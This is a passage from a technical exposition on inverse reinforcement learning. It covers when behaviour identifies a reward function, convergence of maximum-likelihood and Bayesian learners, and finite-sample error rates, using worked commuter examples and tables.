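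Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the next state, which separates two kinds of ambiguity. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call S′-redistribution, moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. They prove that soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies each determine the reward up to exactly these two kinds of change.

This leftover ambiguity is harmless in the environment the data came from, as long as the discount factor stays the same. All the reward functions that fit a noisy person's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, including policies that nobody has tried, so a learner could plan with any of these reward functions.

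A perfectly optimal person's behaviour leaves more uncertainty about their reward function. The reward functions that fit it all have the same best policies, but they can rank inferior policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. That would matter if the best policy were too expensive and we had to choose among the others. Even the best policies are only certain to be the same if the person takes every equally good action at least some of the time.

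### When the leftover ambiguity misleads

Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to illustrate the danger of changed transition probabilities. A person who chooses "right" moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. In an example of the kind they have in mind, reward function A gives 1 for every move that ends further right and −1 for every move that ends further left. Reward function B gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under both, choosing "right" earns 1 on average, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0, so a person behaves identically under A and B.

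When the grid dries out, all moves are straight. Someone with reward A goes right and someone with reward B goes left.

Skalse and Abate measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, with 1 as the largest possible distance. If the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old data equally well are at distance 1 in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

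This is a worst case over all reward functions, including ones with enormous rewards that cancel out. In the table, a car that fails 10% of the time moves the prediction from 50% to 62% under a leaving bonus of 9, and to 99% under a bonus of 90. If the learner has good reason to think that nobody's bonus or penalty for leaving home exceeds 9 units, its error in that new situation is limited. That reason has to come from something other than the trajectories. Skalse and Abate mention one possible source. If the true reward is probably simple, a learner that prefers simple rewards may get close to it.

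Rewards can be hard to infer from people whose patience depends on the delay, even when the environment stays the same. The discount weights so far have been γ^t, but behavioural research suggests that 1/(1 + kt), known as *hyperbolic discounting*, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person who can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

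Skalse and Abate describe three ways a person can respond to this. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership and then goes home, while a *sophisticated* person foresees going home and never buys it. For noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to an adapted form of potential shaping, which again leaves one free number per state.

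The free numbers are a bigger problem when the learner wants to work out what the gym-goer would do if they discounted consistently, with weights γ^t. For k = 1 and any γ other than ½, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds for all three types in nearly every environment with a fixed maximum length. Choosing γ = ½ matches the hyperbolic weights only one step ahead, and in some environments reward functions that produce the same behaviour still have different optimal policies.

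As in the discount row of the table, rewards that cancel under one set of discount weights don't cancel under another. A learner avoids this problem if it keeps the gym-goer's discounting and only predicts what they will do in the same environment. A learner meant to help them be more consistent still has the problem, and it also has to decide whether the gym-goer's judgement is better when they buy the membership or when they skip the gym.

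### Watching the same person in two environments

If a new environment exposes the difference between two candidate rewards, then data from a second environment can rule one of them out. Suppose the learner knows the policy π of a person with discount factor γ and transition probabilities T, and also their policy π̃ under γ̃ and T̃. The reward is the same in both, so Cao and colleagues set the two formulas equal:

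λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′).

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, so there are nk equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v and ṽ. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to an added constant.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a computable test for whether two environments differ enough. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. The test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and stacks these blocks for all the actions. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. It then gives 2n − 1 independent equations,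 one too few to determine the constant.

When only the discount factor changes, the condition simplifies to requiring that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, when stacked, have rank n − 1. The home-and-office example meets this condition, so a learner who sees the commuter choose 50/50 at γ = 0.9, and then leave home 73% of the time and leave the office 27% of the time at γ = 0.8, can conclude that v(1) − v(2) is 10.

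The same person observed before and after a road closure seems a more realistic source of data than two people with identical tastes but different patience, provided the person's tastes haven't changed in between. The equations offer a partial check on that, because if no reward function satisfies them all, at least one assumption must be false.

Meeting the rank condition doesn't guarantee a usable answer. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. In the unreliable car example, suppose the learner knows the policy with the reliable car exactly. With a 10% failure rate, the commuter leaves home on 62.5% of days if v(1) − v(2) is 10 and on 61.3% if it is 9. Estimating v(1) − v(2) with a standard error of one unit therefore takes about 1,700 days at home. If the car fails only 1% of the time,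 it takes about 160,000. Rolland and colleagues add that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, so checking it with estimated probabilities can give the wrong answer.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which depends on its own past but not on what the commuter does. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days doesn't change the commuter's decisions, because they can't affect how many days are sunny. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state contains a variable like this, the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant. Economic models contain many such variables, including stock prices and customer demand.

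This ambiguity shouldn't be much of a problem for a learner. It matters in a new environment only if reward changes that made no difference in the observed environments would make a difference there. For example, the value the commuter places on sunshine is irrelevant wherever they can't affect the weather they get, but it would matter if their employer let them work from Spain. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward compatible with two observed people leads to an optimal policy in a third environment, even if that reward isn't the true one.

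A deadline can make a second environment unnecessary for identifying the reward. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the learner knows the value of the final state, the way choices change as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant. It takes at most d + 1 steps when actions have deterministic outcomes, the person can remain in the starting state, and every other state is at most d steps away. In the home-and-office example, two steps are enough. The final choice shows how much better one action is than the other in each state, since nothing comes afterwards, and the choice before it shows how the two states compare.

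### Environments the learner designs

Amin and Singh ask how much a learner could find out if it could choose the environments. They assume a perfectly optimal person whose rewards depend only on the state. Such a person's behaviour never reveals the zero point or the units of the rewards (there is no known λ to set the units), so the aim is to recover everything else.

If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, it first pairs up the states and lets the person in each state either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The choice shows which of the two is better. A single experiment can test all the pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the remaining candidates finds the best state, and another series of experiments finds the worst in the same way. In each of the other states, the learner then offers the person a choice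 between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. By halving the range of α each time, it finds the value at which the person is indifferent, which gives the state's position between worst and best.

The number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error as a fraction of the distance between worst and best. For 1,000 states and an error of 1%, about 27 experiments are enough.

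Nobody can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also study a learner that can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose a person always walks to square x. They might care only about x, or they might also like square y, which is on the way. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away and the person settles for y at 4 steps, the learner finds out that y has value and roughly how much. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Across 100 random mazes and a range of settings, even the best result from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Amin and Singh's algorithm instead chooses each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

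### Ruling out rewards in advance

In most applications, the learner has only one environment and cannot choose its design, so the remaining option is to consider fewer reward functions. Suppose the learner assumes that the commuter's reward depends only on where they are, and not on whether they stay or switch. In the formula, staying at home and leaving home then have equal rewards only if v(1) = v(2). This rules out a leaving bonus and leaves indifference as the only explanation. Rolland and colleagues observe that, if a reward of this kind exists, the condition for this to work in general is the same rank condition as for two discount factors. But if the commuter does have a leaving bonus, the learner will wrongly conclude that they are indifferent, and no trajectory from this environment will contradict that conclusion.

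A more flexible restriction is to make the reward a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and traffic lights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for whether behaviour then determines the weights w. It uses the *Hessian* H(w), a matrix that describes how sharply the quality of the fit falls as the weights move away from the best ones. In their setting it equals λ times the Fisher information in one trajectory, and it can also be written as

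H(w) = (1/λ) Σ E[A_t A_tᵀ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of a trajectory. The vector A_t has one entry per feature: how much more of that feature the chosen action leads to, over the rest of the trip, than the person's average choice in the same state. The data identify the weights if H(w) has no flat direction, which means that every change in the weights affects behaviour somewhere.

Suppose every road in the city has one traffic light for every two minutes of driving. If the learner raises the penalty per light by two units and lowers the penalty per minute by one, the total penalty for every route stays the same. This change is a flat direction, and more trips on these roads will never remove it. A single road with a different ratio of lights to minutes could remove it, if the commuter had a real choice between that road and another.

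Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the flat directions do not depend on the true weights. Before recording any trips, a learner with a road map and a list of features can therefore work out which preferences the data could ever reveal.

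## Under what conditions is convergence to the true preferences guaranteed?

Even when behaviour could in principle reveal a preference, a learner still has to infer it from a finite, noisy record. Statisticians have a standard proof that the learner will find the true preference given enough trajectories, but every step of the proof assumes something that may be false of a real person.

### Why the best fit approaches the truth

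Let P_r(τ) be the probability that a person with reward function r produces the trajectory τ. A maximum-likelihood learner picks the r with the highest average log-likelihood over the n recorded trajectories:

L_n(r) = (1/n) Σ log P_r(τ_i).

For any one candidate r, this is an average over trajectories, so by the law of large numbers it approaches its expected value, L(r).

The expected value is highest at the true behaviour. If P* is the real distribution of trajectories, candidate r falls short of the maximum by

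E[log P*(τ)] − E[log P_r(τ)] = KL(P*, P_r).

This KL divergence is never negative. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(P_r/P*) is at most the logarithm of the average of P_r/P*. That second average is a sum of probabilities under P_r, so it is at most one and its logarithm is at most zero. The divergence is zero only if P_r and P* are the same distribution.

If only one reward function in the learner's set produces P*, then L has a single maximum, at the true reward. As L_n converges to L, the reward function that maximizes L_n must therefore converge to the true reward.

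For the commuter who finds the ring road two minutes better, with λ = 1, the expected log-likelihood per morning is −0.365 at the true value, −0.432 at one minute and −0.406 at three. Over 100 mornings, the total log-likelihood at the true value is on average 6.7 higher than at one minute and 4.1 higher than at three. These gaps grow in proportion to the number of mornings, while their random fluctuations grow only as its square root.

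### Where the proof can break

The law of large numbers needs independent trajectories, or a suitable limit on how they depend on each other. Suppose the commuter chooses by the noisily rational formula on the first morning and then repeats that choice forever out of habit. The record contains only one real choice, however long it gets. The estimated preference for the road taken that morning grows towards infinity, and there is a 12% chance that this is the worse road. A habit that lasts only a week slows convergence but doesn't prevent it, because the commuter makes a new choice every week.

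One long trajectory can replace many separate ones if the person keeps returning to every state. Cao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a soft-optimal person: from each state, some sequence of actions must lead to each other state with positive probability. Such a person tries every action now and then, so every combination of state and action recurs for ever, and the learner can estimate the transition probabilities from the same record. The condition fails if the commuter can resign. The record may go on for decades after that, but it contains no more commuting. Separate trajectories avoid this problem by starting afresh, although they can still miss rarely visited states. (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance that N independent trajectories miss at least one of S reachable states by S(1 − p)^N,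 where p is the smallest chance that a trajectory visits any given state.)

The last step of the proof also needs a restriction on the set of reward functions. Each L_n(r) approaches L(r), but if there are infinitely many candidates, L_n(r) may still be far above L(r) for some of them at any given n, and a learner that maximizes L_n will pick one of those. Suppose the learner allows the commuter's liking for the bridge to change freely with the date. For any record, some reward function then makes every choice in it almost certain but is useless for predicting tomorrow's choice. More data doesn't fix this, because each new day adds another free parameter.

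Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prevent this by making the reward a weighted sum of a fixed number of bounded features and limiting the size of the weights. The limit must be large enough to allow the true weights. If a learner allows a difference of at most one minute between the roads, its estimate will stay at one minute however much data it gets, and it will predict the ring road on 73% of mornings although the commuter takes it on 88%.

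If the log-likelihood is strictly concave, the weights don't need to be bounded, since a concave function can't rise again once it has passed its peak. Reverdy and Leonard use this property for choices among options whose values are weighted sums of known features. In their simulations, the average estimate from few choices made the simulated person look too consistent. By about 100 choices, the spread of the estimates closely matched the theory. But in another simulation, the decision-maker knew little about the options and spent most of its first 100 choices exploring at random. The confidence intervals for two of the three parameters were then many orders of magnitude wider than the parameters themselves.

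The behavioural model must also be true. If no reward function in the learner's set produces the real behaviour, the estimate converges to the one whose predicted behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the real behaviour. Even a perfect fit isn't enough, because choices determine only the ratio of preference to noise. If the commuter has a noise level of 2 and the learner assumes 1, a two-minute preference looks exactly like a one-minute one. The problem is well-specified in the sense that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use, and the proof holds, but the estimate converges to half the true preference.

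Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) deal with this in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by setting the noise level to 1 as a convention and measuring rewards in those units. This is legitimate as long as nobody later interprets the resulting values as minutes.

Finally, the proof requires identifiability. Without it, every reward function that produces the real behaviour maximises L, and the estimate approaches this set of functions but not necessarily any one of them. The function a maximum-likelihood learner returns may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as where its search began.

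### The same argument for Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner doesn't pick a winner, so the proof compares probabilities instead. Take the reward functions whose predictions are at least d away from the truth, measured by KL divergence per trajectory. Relative to the true reward, their likelihood shrinks roughly as exp(−nd). The likelihood of reward functions within some small ε of the truth shrinks no faster than about exp(−nε). So the posterior probability of the distant group is at most about

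exp(−n(d − ε)) / (prior probability of being within ε of the truth).

Since ε can be smaller than d, this goes to zero, provided the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth.

The prior weight on the true preference hardly matters as long as it is above zero. If the commuter prefers the ring road by two minutes but the learner starts out thinking a two-minute preference for the bridge is a million times more likely, about nine mornings at λ = 1 are enough on average to bring the odds back to even. No data can raise a weight of zero, because updating multiplies it by the likelihood. A learner certain that nobody prefers the ring road will end up concluding that the commuter is indifferent, which is the closest to the truth its prior allows.

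This sketch leaves out the case of infinitely many candidates, which Bayesian learners face too. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem handles it by requiring statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from all distant alternatives, with error probabilities that approach zero as the data grow.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use Schwartz's theorem to prove what they describe as the first guarantee of this kind for a Bayesian IRL algorithm. The learner has n recorded state-action pairs from a new person and, unusually, m pairs from other people whose reward functions are already known, such as clinicians who state the goals of treatment in their notes.

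Instead of assuming a formula for how rewards produce actions, the learner estimates the relationship from the second group by *kernel density estimation*, which counts nearby examples and gives closer ones more weight:

p̂(s, a | R) = Σ K((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) K′(R, R_j) / Σ K′(R, R_j).

Both sums run over the m known examples, and the weights K and K′ shrink with distance. In effect, the estimate is how often people with rewards similar to R did something similar to a in a situation similar to s. The learner then applies Bayes' rule to the new person's n choices.

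By the theorem, the posterior probability of reward functions whose predictions are within any fixed distance of the true predictions approaches 1, where distance is the total absolute difference between the predicted probabilities. The prior must put weight near the truth, in the sense above, and the set of reward functions must be closed and bounded. Both n and m must grow without limit, and the known reward functions must cover the whole set of candidates.

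Mandyam and colleagues point out that the theorem gives no convergence rate. It also does not specify how quickly m must grow relative to n. The proof first lets m grow until the estimated likelihood is exact, and only then applies Schwartz's result. If m stays fixed, small errors in the estimated log-likelihood add up over the n choices, and the posterior can concentrate away from the true preferences.

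Another assumption is that the likelihood changes smoothly with the reward. The optimal demonstrators in the paper's experiments seem to violate this, since their behaviour changes abruptly when a small change in reward makes a different action best. Each experiment also used only two to four known reward functions, far too few to cover the candidates. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean put the highest reward in the correct corner but was wrong about several other squares.

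The theorem allows errors of that sort when they don't affect behaviour. It guarantees that the posterior concentrates on the class of rewards equivalent to the true one, but doesn't specify how the posterior divides its probability within that class.

### Where the prior always wins

Inside the class, the prior decides. If r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour, they have the same likelihood for every possible record, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

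P(r₁ | data) / P(r₂ | data) = P(r₁) / P(r₂).

This holds after one trajectory and after a billion.

The commuter who is equally likely to stay or switch between home and office each day might be indifferent, or might get a large bonus for leaving home that exactly balances the penalty for coming back. Suppose one learner starts with 90% on indifference and 10% on the bonus, and a second learner starts with the reverse. After ten thousand days, both will have dismissed every explanation that predicts something other than 50/50, but they will still be at 90–10 and 10–90. They make the same predictions for an ordinary day. For the last choice before the job ends, when only the immediate reward counts, the first learner gives a 55% chance that the commuter leaves home and the second gives 95%. Observing that choice would help distinguish the two explanations, but it occurs only once per job.

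A prior that favours simple rewards works in the same way. It may well be sensible, but more data never reduces its influence within the class, and the trajectories can't show that it is wrong.

Economists often single out one reward function by assuming a *normalisation*. A common one fixes the reward of a reference action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state under any known reference policy leaves exactly one reward function in the class. If the normalisation is true, the learner can recover the true reward from the policy and the transition probabilities.

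If the normalisation is slightly wrong, the learned rewards can be far off. Suppose the leaving bonus is real, so that staying at home earns 0.31, staying at the office earns −0.69, leaving home earns 9.31 and returning earns −9.69. A learner who sets both rewards for staying to zero gets each wrong by less than one unit. But the only reward function that then fits the 50/50 behaviour is zero everywhere, so the learner misses a bonus of 9.31 and a penalty of 9.69. These errors are large because the normalisation removes a permanent difference of one unit a day between home and office, which is worth ten units at γ = 0.9.

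### Predictions can converge when the reward doesn't

For many purposes it doesn't matter which reward in the class is the true one, because they all rank policies in the same order. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is also the same under every reward in the class, so a learner can calculate it using λ log π in place of the true reward.

The result also covers some changes the person hasn't faced yet, such as losing an option. Suppose the employer stops letting people return to working from home once they have come into the office. Under both explanations of the 50/50 commuter, the chance of leaving home drops from one half to about one in six, because a soft-optimal person values having a choice and leaving now gives it up. The two learners with opposite priors would agree on this forecast. They could still disagree if the transition probabilities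 or the discount factor changed.

Even when the reward is identifiable, predictions can converge long before the reward estimate does. At λ = 1, a commuter with a five-minute preference for the ring road takes it on 99.3% of mornings, and one with an eight-minute preference takes it on 99.97%. A learner that can't distinguish these two commuters already predicts almost every trip correctly, but it can't predict whether a six-minute delay on the ring road would make the commuter take the bridge.

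### Finding the best fit

The results above concern the reward function with the highest likelihood or the exact posterior, which a computer still has to find. For single choices among options with linear values, Reverdy and Leonard's concavity result ensures that any standard hill-climbing algorithm will reach the maximum likelihood.

With trajectories it depends on the method. The feature-matching procedure, which adjusts the weights until predicted and observed feature counts agree, minimises

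J*(r) − (average reward of the recorded trajectories under r),

where J*(r) is the most that a person with reward r could expect to collect, entropy bonus included. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this quantity is convex in r, so it has no false minima. When every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map without traffic, minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood.

When outcomes are random, the two differ by a term that reflects luck, meaning how much better or worse the states the person reached were than expected. Luck averages to zero, so with unlimited data both methods have the same best fit. But the likelihood can lose its convenient shape. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two steps and two states, x and y. In the first step, the person can either go to y for certain or take a gamble that leads to x or y with equal chance. In the second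 step, one action earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and the other earns nothing. The record is a single trajectory in which the person takes the gamble, lands in y and collects θ_y.

| θ_x | θ_y | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is halfway between the other two and fits worse than either, so an algorithm that only accepts improvements is no longer guaranteed to reach the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider it unclear whether maximum likelihood is computationally feasible in general when outcomes are random.

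If the search for the maximum-likelihood estimate stops early, it leaves an error that more data won't remove. The error bound includes the shortfall in average log-likelihood as a separate term that doesn't shrink with n. For the commuter with the two-minute preference, stopping when the log-likelihood is 0.01 per morning below its maximum can leave the estimate wrong by about 0.4 minutes, however long the record is.

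## How fast does the error shrink as trajectories accumulate?

Knowing how fast an estimate converges helps in deciding whether to record a hundred trajectories or a million. When a person repeats one choice on n mornings, the standard error falls as 1/√n. Whole trajectories are harder, because each action also reflects the person's plans for the rest of the trip, and until recently the guarantees for them were weaker. Those guarantees concerned the *excess risk*, which is how much worse the estimated reward would fit unlimited data than the best reward the learner could choose. In the earlier results that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list, from 2007 to 2023, the bound on excess risk falls as 1/√n, where n is now the number of trajectories, and grows with the square of their length. In May 2026 they proved that the excess risk falls as 1/n.

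### The 2026 theorem

The theorem is about the feature-matching method. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as minutes and traffic lights, with weights w. Let φ̂ be the average feature totals in the n recorded trajectories. The learner picks the weights ŵ that minimise

L̂(w) = J*(w) − w·φ̂,

where J*(w) is again the best expected total, entropy bonus included. With unlimited data, φ̂ would equal the true average φ̄, and the minimum would be at some w*. If the model is well-specified, w* is the person's true weights.

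Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight each error by how much it affects behaviour. They take the Hessian H, the curvature of the loss at w*, and define

‖ŵ − w*‖²_H = (ŵ − w*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w*).

An error counts for a lot in a direction where changing the weights changes behaviour sharply, and for little where it hardly does. Once n is large enough, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖ŵ − w*‖²_H ≤ C [ D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(κn²) ].

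Here C is a constant, B bounds the size of a trajectory's feature totals, and κ, which must be positive, is the curvature in the flattest direction. D is the *effective dimension*, which equals λd if the model is well-specified and every action has a deterministic outcome. The second term falls as 1/n², so only the first matters when n is large.

Dividing the right-hand side by λ gives a bound of the same form on the excess KL divergence, which measures how much worse ŵ predicts new trajectories than w* does. When ŵ is close to w*, this divergence is roughly proportional to the squared error in the weights: λ times the KL divergence between the behaviours of w* and ŵ is between 0.37 and 0.72 times that squared error.

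### Squared errors and errors

The squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, so the error itself falls only as 1/√n, as it does for a single repeated choice. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

The excess risk also behaves like a squared error, because near the minimum it grows with the square of the weights' distance from their best values. An excess risk of order 1/√n therefore guarantees only that the error in the weights is of order 1/n^(1/4).

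| Guarantee | Excess risk | Error in the weights | Trajectories to halve the excess risk | Trajectories to halve the error in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1/√n | 1/n^(1/4) | 4 times as many | 16 times as many |
| 2026 | 1/n | 1/√n | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |

For feature matching, classical statistics already predicted the lower row in the limit of infinite data, with an average squared error of D/n. The 2026 result added a proof for finite n.

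### Why feature counts control the error

Write Δ = φ̂ − φ̄ for the error in the average feature counts. The loss the learner minimises differs from the ideal loss L only by a linear term:

L̂(w) = L(w) − w·Δ.

So a finite record tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. Since ŵ minimises the tilted loss, L(ŵ) − ŵ·Δ can't exceed L(w*) − w*·Δ, and rearranging gives

L(ŵ) − L(w*) ≤ (ŵ − w*)·Δ.

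Feature counts are averages over n trajectories, so Δ is of order 1/√n. If we know only that the weights in ŵ are bounded, the right-hand side is also of order 1/√n, which is the slow rate. But the loss curves upward around its minimum, so a small Δ moves the minimum by a distance roughly proportional to Δ. The distance ŵ − w* is therefore also of order 1/√n, and its product with Δ is of order 1/n.

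When the gap Δ between the observed and true feature averages is small, the minimum of the loss shifts by about H⁻¹Δ, where H is the curvature. Suppose a commuter with λ = 1 finds the ring road two minutes better than the bridge, and the only feature is whether the trip uses the ring road. The true average of that feature is 0.881. If the commuter takes the ring road on 91 mornings out of 100, Δ is 0.029. The curvature is p(1 − p)/λ = 0.105, so the estimate should move by about 0.28 minutes. It actually moves by 0.31, because the curvature falls as the estimate rises.

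If the curvature could fall too quickly, the loss might become nearly flat a short distance from its minimum, and a slight tilt would move the estimate a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out by proving that the loss is *pseudo-self-concordant*. Moving the weights by a distance x changes the curvature in any direction by a factor of at most exp(Ax/λ), where A limits how far a trajectory's actions can push its feature totals above or below what the person's average choices would give. For the commuter, A is 1, so raising the preference from two minutes to three can reduce the curvature by a factor of at most 2.7, and the actual factor is 2.3.

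### No method can do better than 1/n

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound for a well-specified model with deterministic outcomes. Even if the learner already knows that the true weights lie in some tiny region, for large enough n every method has a squared error of at least cλd/n, with probability at least one half, for some true weights in that region.

The proof uses at least 8^d candidate weight vectors in a small part of the region, spaced so that any estimate with a smaller error would identify the right one. With ten features, there are about a billion candidates, and identifying one takes 30 bits of information. The candidates are so close together that n trajectories supply at most 2.5 bits. As n grows, the spacing has to shrink as 1/√n to keep the information this low, so the error bound shrinks at the same rate.

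The upper and lower bounds shrink at the same rate, but their constants differ greatly. For very large n, the proofs show that the squared error is below about 18λd/n with 95% confidence, while the constant c in the lower bound is only about 0.00014. Classical theory gives an average squared error of λd/n, which lies between the two bounds and is the natural estimate to use.

### Ten features and a thousand trajectories

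Suppose the model is well specified and outcomes are deterministic, with d = 10, λ = 1 and n = 1,000. The average squared error in the Hessian norm is about λd/n = 0.01, and the average excess KL divergence is about d/(2n) = 0.005 per trip. The fitted model's predictions are so close to the true ones that an observer would need about 900 further trips, on average, to favour the true weights over the fitted ones by odds of 100 to 1.

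The error is this small because the list of features is short. A learner who copies turns instead of inferring a reward would have to estimate the probability of each turn at each junction. For 1,000 junctions with three options each, that is 2,000 free numbers, and the excess KL divergence for a long record is about 2,000/(2n), or 200 times as large as with ten features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that copying gets the same rate as IRL if ten numbers are enough to describe the policy directly. IRL therefore has the advantage only when the reward has a shorter correct description than the policy.

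The error can be small in the Hessian norm even when individual weights have large errors. Each of the ten directions contributes about λ/n = 0.001 to the total, whatever its curvature. But in a direction with curvature h, the standard error of the weights is √(λ/(nh)), which grows as h shrinks.

| Curvature h | Standard error after 1,000 trajectories | Trajectories for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
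| 1 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100,000 |

### Nearly flat directions

Nearly flat directions come from features that almost always change together. Suppose the bridge usually takes two minutes longer than the ring road and has one more traffic light. The commuter's penalty is 1 per minute and 0.5 per light, so the ring road is better by 2.5. If this were the only choice the commuter faced, we could not identify the two penalties separately.

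Now suppose that on ten mornings out of 1,000, a diversion leaves the bridge two minutes slower but gives it one light *fewer* than the ring road. The ring road is then better by 1.5. The weights are now identifiable, and with λ = 1 the Fisher information gives these standard errors after 1,000 mornings:

- 0.12 for the ring road's usual advantage of 2.5;
- 0.82 for its advantage of 1.5 under the diversion;
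- 0.41 for the penalty per light, which is half the difference between the two advantages.

With data from almost three years of daily commutes, the learner predicts ordinary mornings very well, but its estimate of the light penalty is still too uncertain to show that the commuter minds traffic lights at all. Reducing the standard error of that estimate to 0.1 would take about 17,000 mornings, or about 1,000 if the diversion were in place half the time.

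Even the figure of 0.41 is optimistic, because it comes from a formula for long records and this record has only ten informative mornings. There is a 13% chance that the commuter takes the ring road on all ten. In that case, the best-fitting advantage under the diversion is infinite, and only the learner's limit on the weights keeps the estimate finite.

### When the record is too short for the theorem

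This kind of accident is why the theorem requires a minimum number of trajectories. The tilt has to be small enough to keep ŵ in the region around w* where the curvature stays within a factor of e of its value at w*. The required n is of order

A log(1/δ)/(λκ) × max(AD/λ, B).

A flat direction makes κ small and raises the threshold in proportion.

The threshold is high even without flat directions. With ten features, a well-specified model, deterministic outcomes and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof and the general limit A = 2B give a threshold of about 30,000 trajectories in the best case, however the features are scaled. The example with n = 1,000 falls well short of this, so the theorem doesn't prove its estimate of 0.005 for the excess KL divergence. The estimate may still be right, because the threshold is sufficient but probably far from necessary.

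Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a second version that holds for any n, but its bound on the excess KL divergence is larger by a factor of up to 1 + 2AW/λ, where W is the limit on the size of the weights. Its bound on the squared error in the weights is larger by up to the square of that factor. If feature totals are at most 1, W is 5 and the curvature is as favourable as it can be, this version guarantees an excess KL divergence of at most 3 after 1,000 trajectories, which is about 600 times the classical estimate.

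Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a more useful guarantee with a different analysis, adapted from a general result about maximum likelihood. It needs no minimum n and bounds the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are on a scale from 0 to 2. For the same 1,000 trajectories, the constants give a bound of about 0.37. This is still loose compared with the classical estimate of about 0.0025, but it does rule out larger distances. The bound falls as d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. It applies only to the behaviour, so it doesn't directly limit the error in the weights.

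### When the environment is random

If actions have uncertain outcomes, feature counts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the person's choices. The effective dimension then has two parts:

D = λd + tr(Σ_luck H⁻¹),

where Σ_luck measures how much luck makes the feature totals vary, and "tr" adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose the only feature is minutes, the bridge takes two minutes longer on average, each minute lowers the commuter's reward by 1, and λ = 1. On either road, traffic adds or removes a random amount of time with a standard deviation of five minutes. The choice of road contributes 0.42 to the variance of the trip's length and traffic contributes 25, so D is about 60 even with only one feature.

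Feature matching relies on the average length of the recorded trips, so a run of bad traffic makes it underestimate how much the commuter minds long trips. A maximum-likelihood learner uses only the commuter's choice of road, so traffic after the choice doesn't affect its estimate. To estimate the penalty per minute with a standard error of 0.1, maximum likelihood needs about 240 mornings of data, while feature matching needs about 14,400.

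Random starting points cause the same problem, but the learner can easily fix it by predicting feature counts from the recorded starting points instead of their long-run frequencies. If nothing else is random, feature matching and maximum likelihood then give the same estimate.

Luck later in the trajectory has no such simple remedy. Maximum likelihood needs less data than feature matching, but its loss can have false minima, which feature matching avoids. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a similar analysis of maximum likelihood would remove the statistical gap for well-specified models. It remains open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical, even for problems with few states.

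### Rates without a list of features

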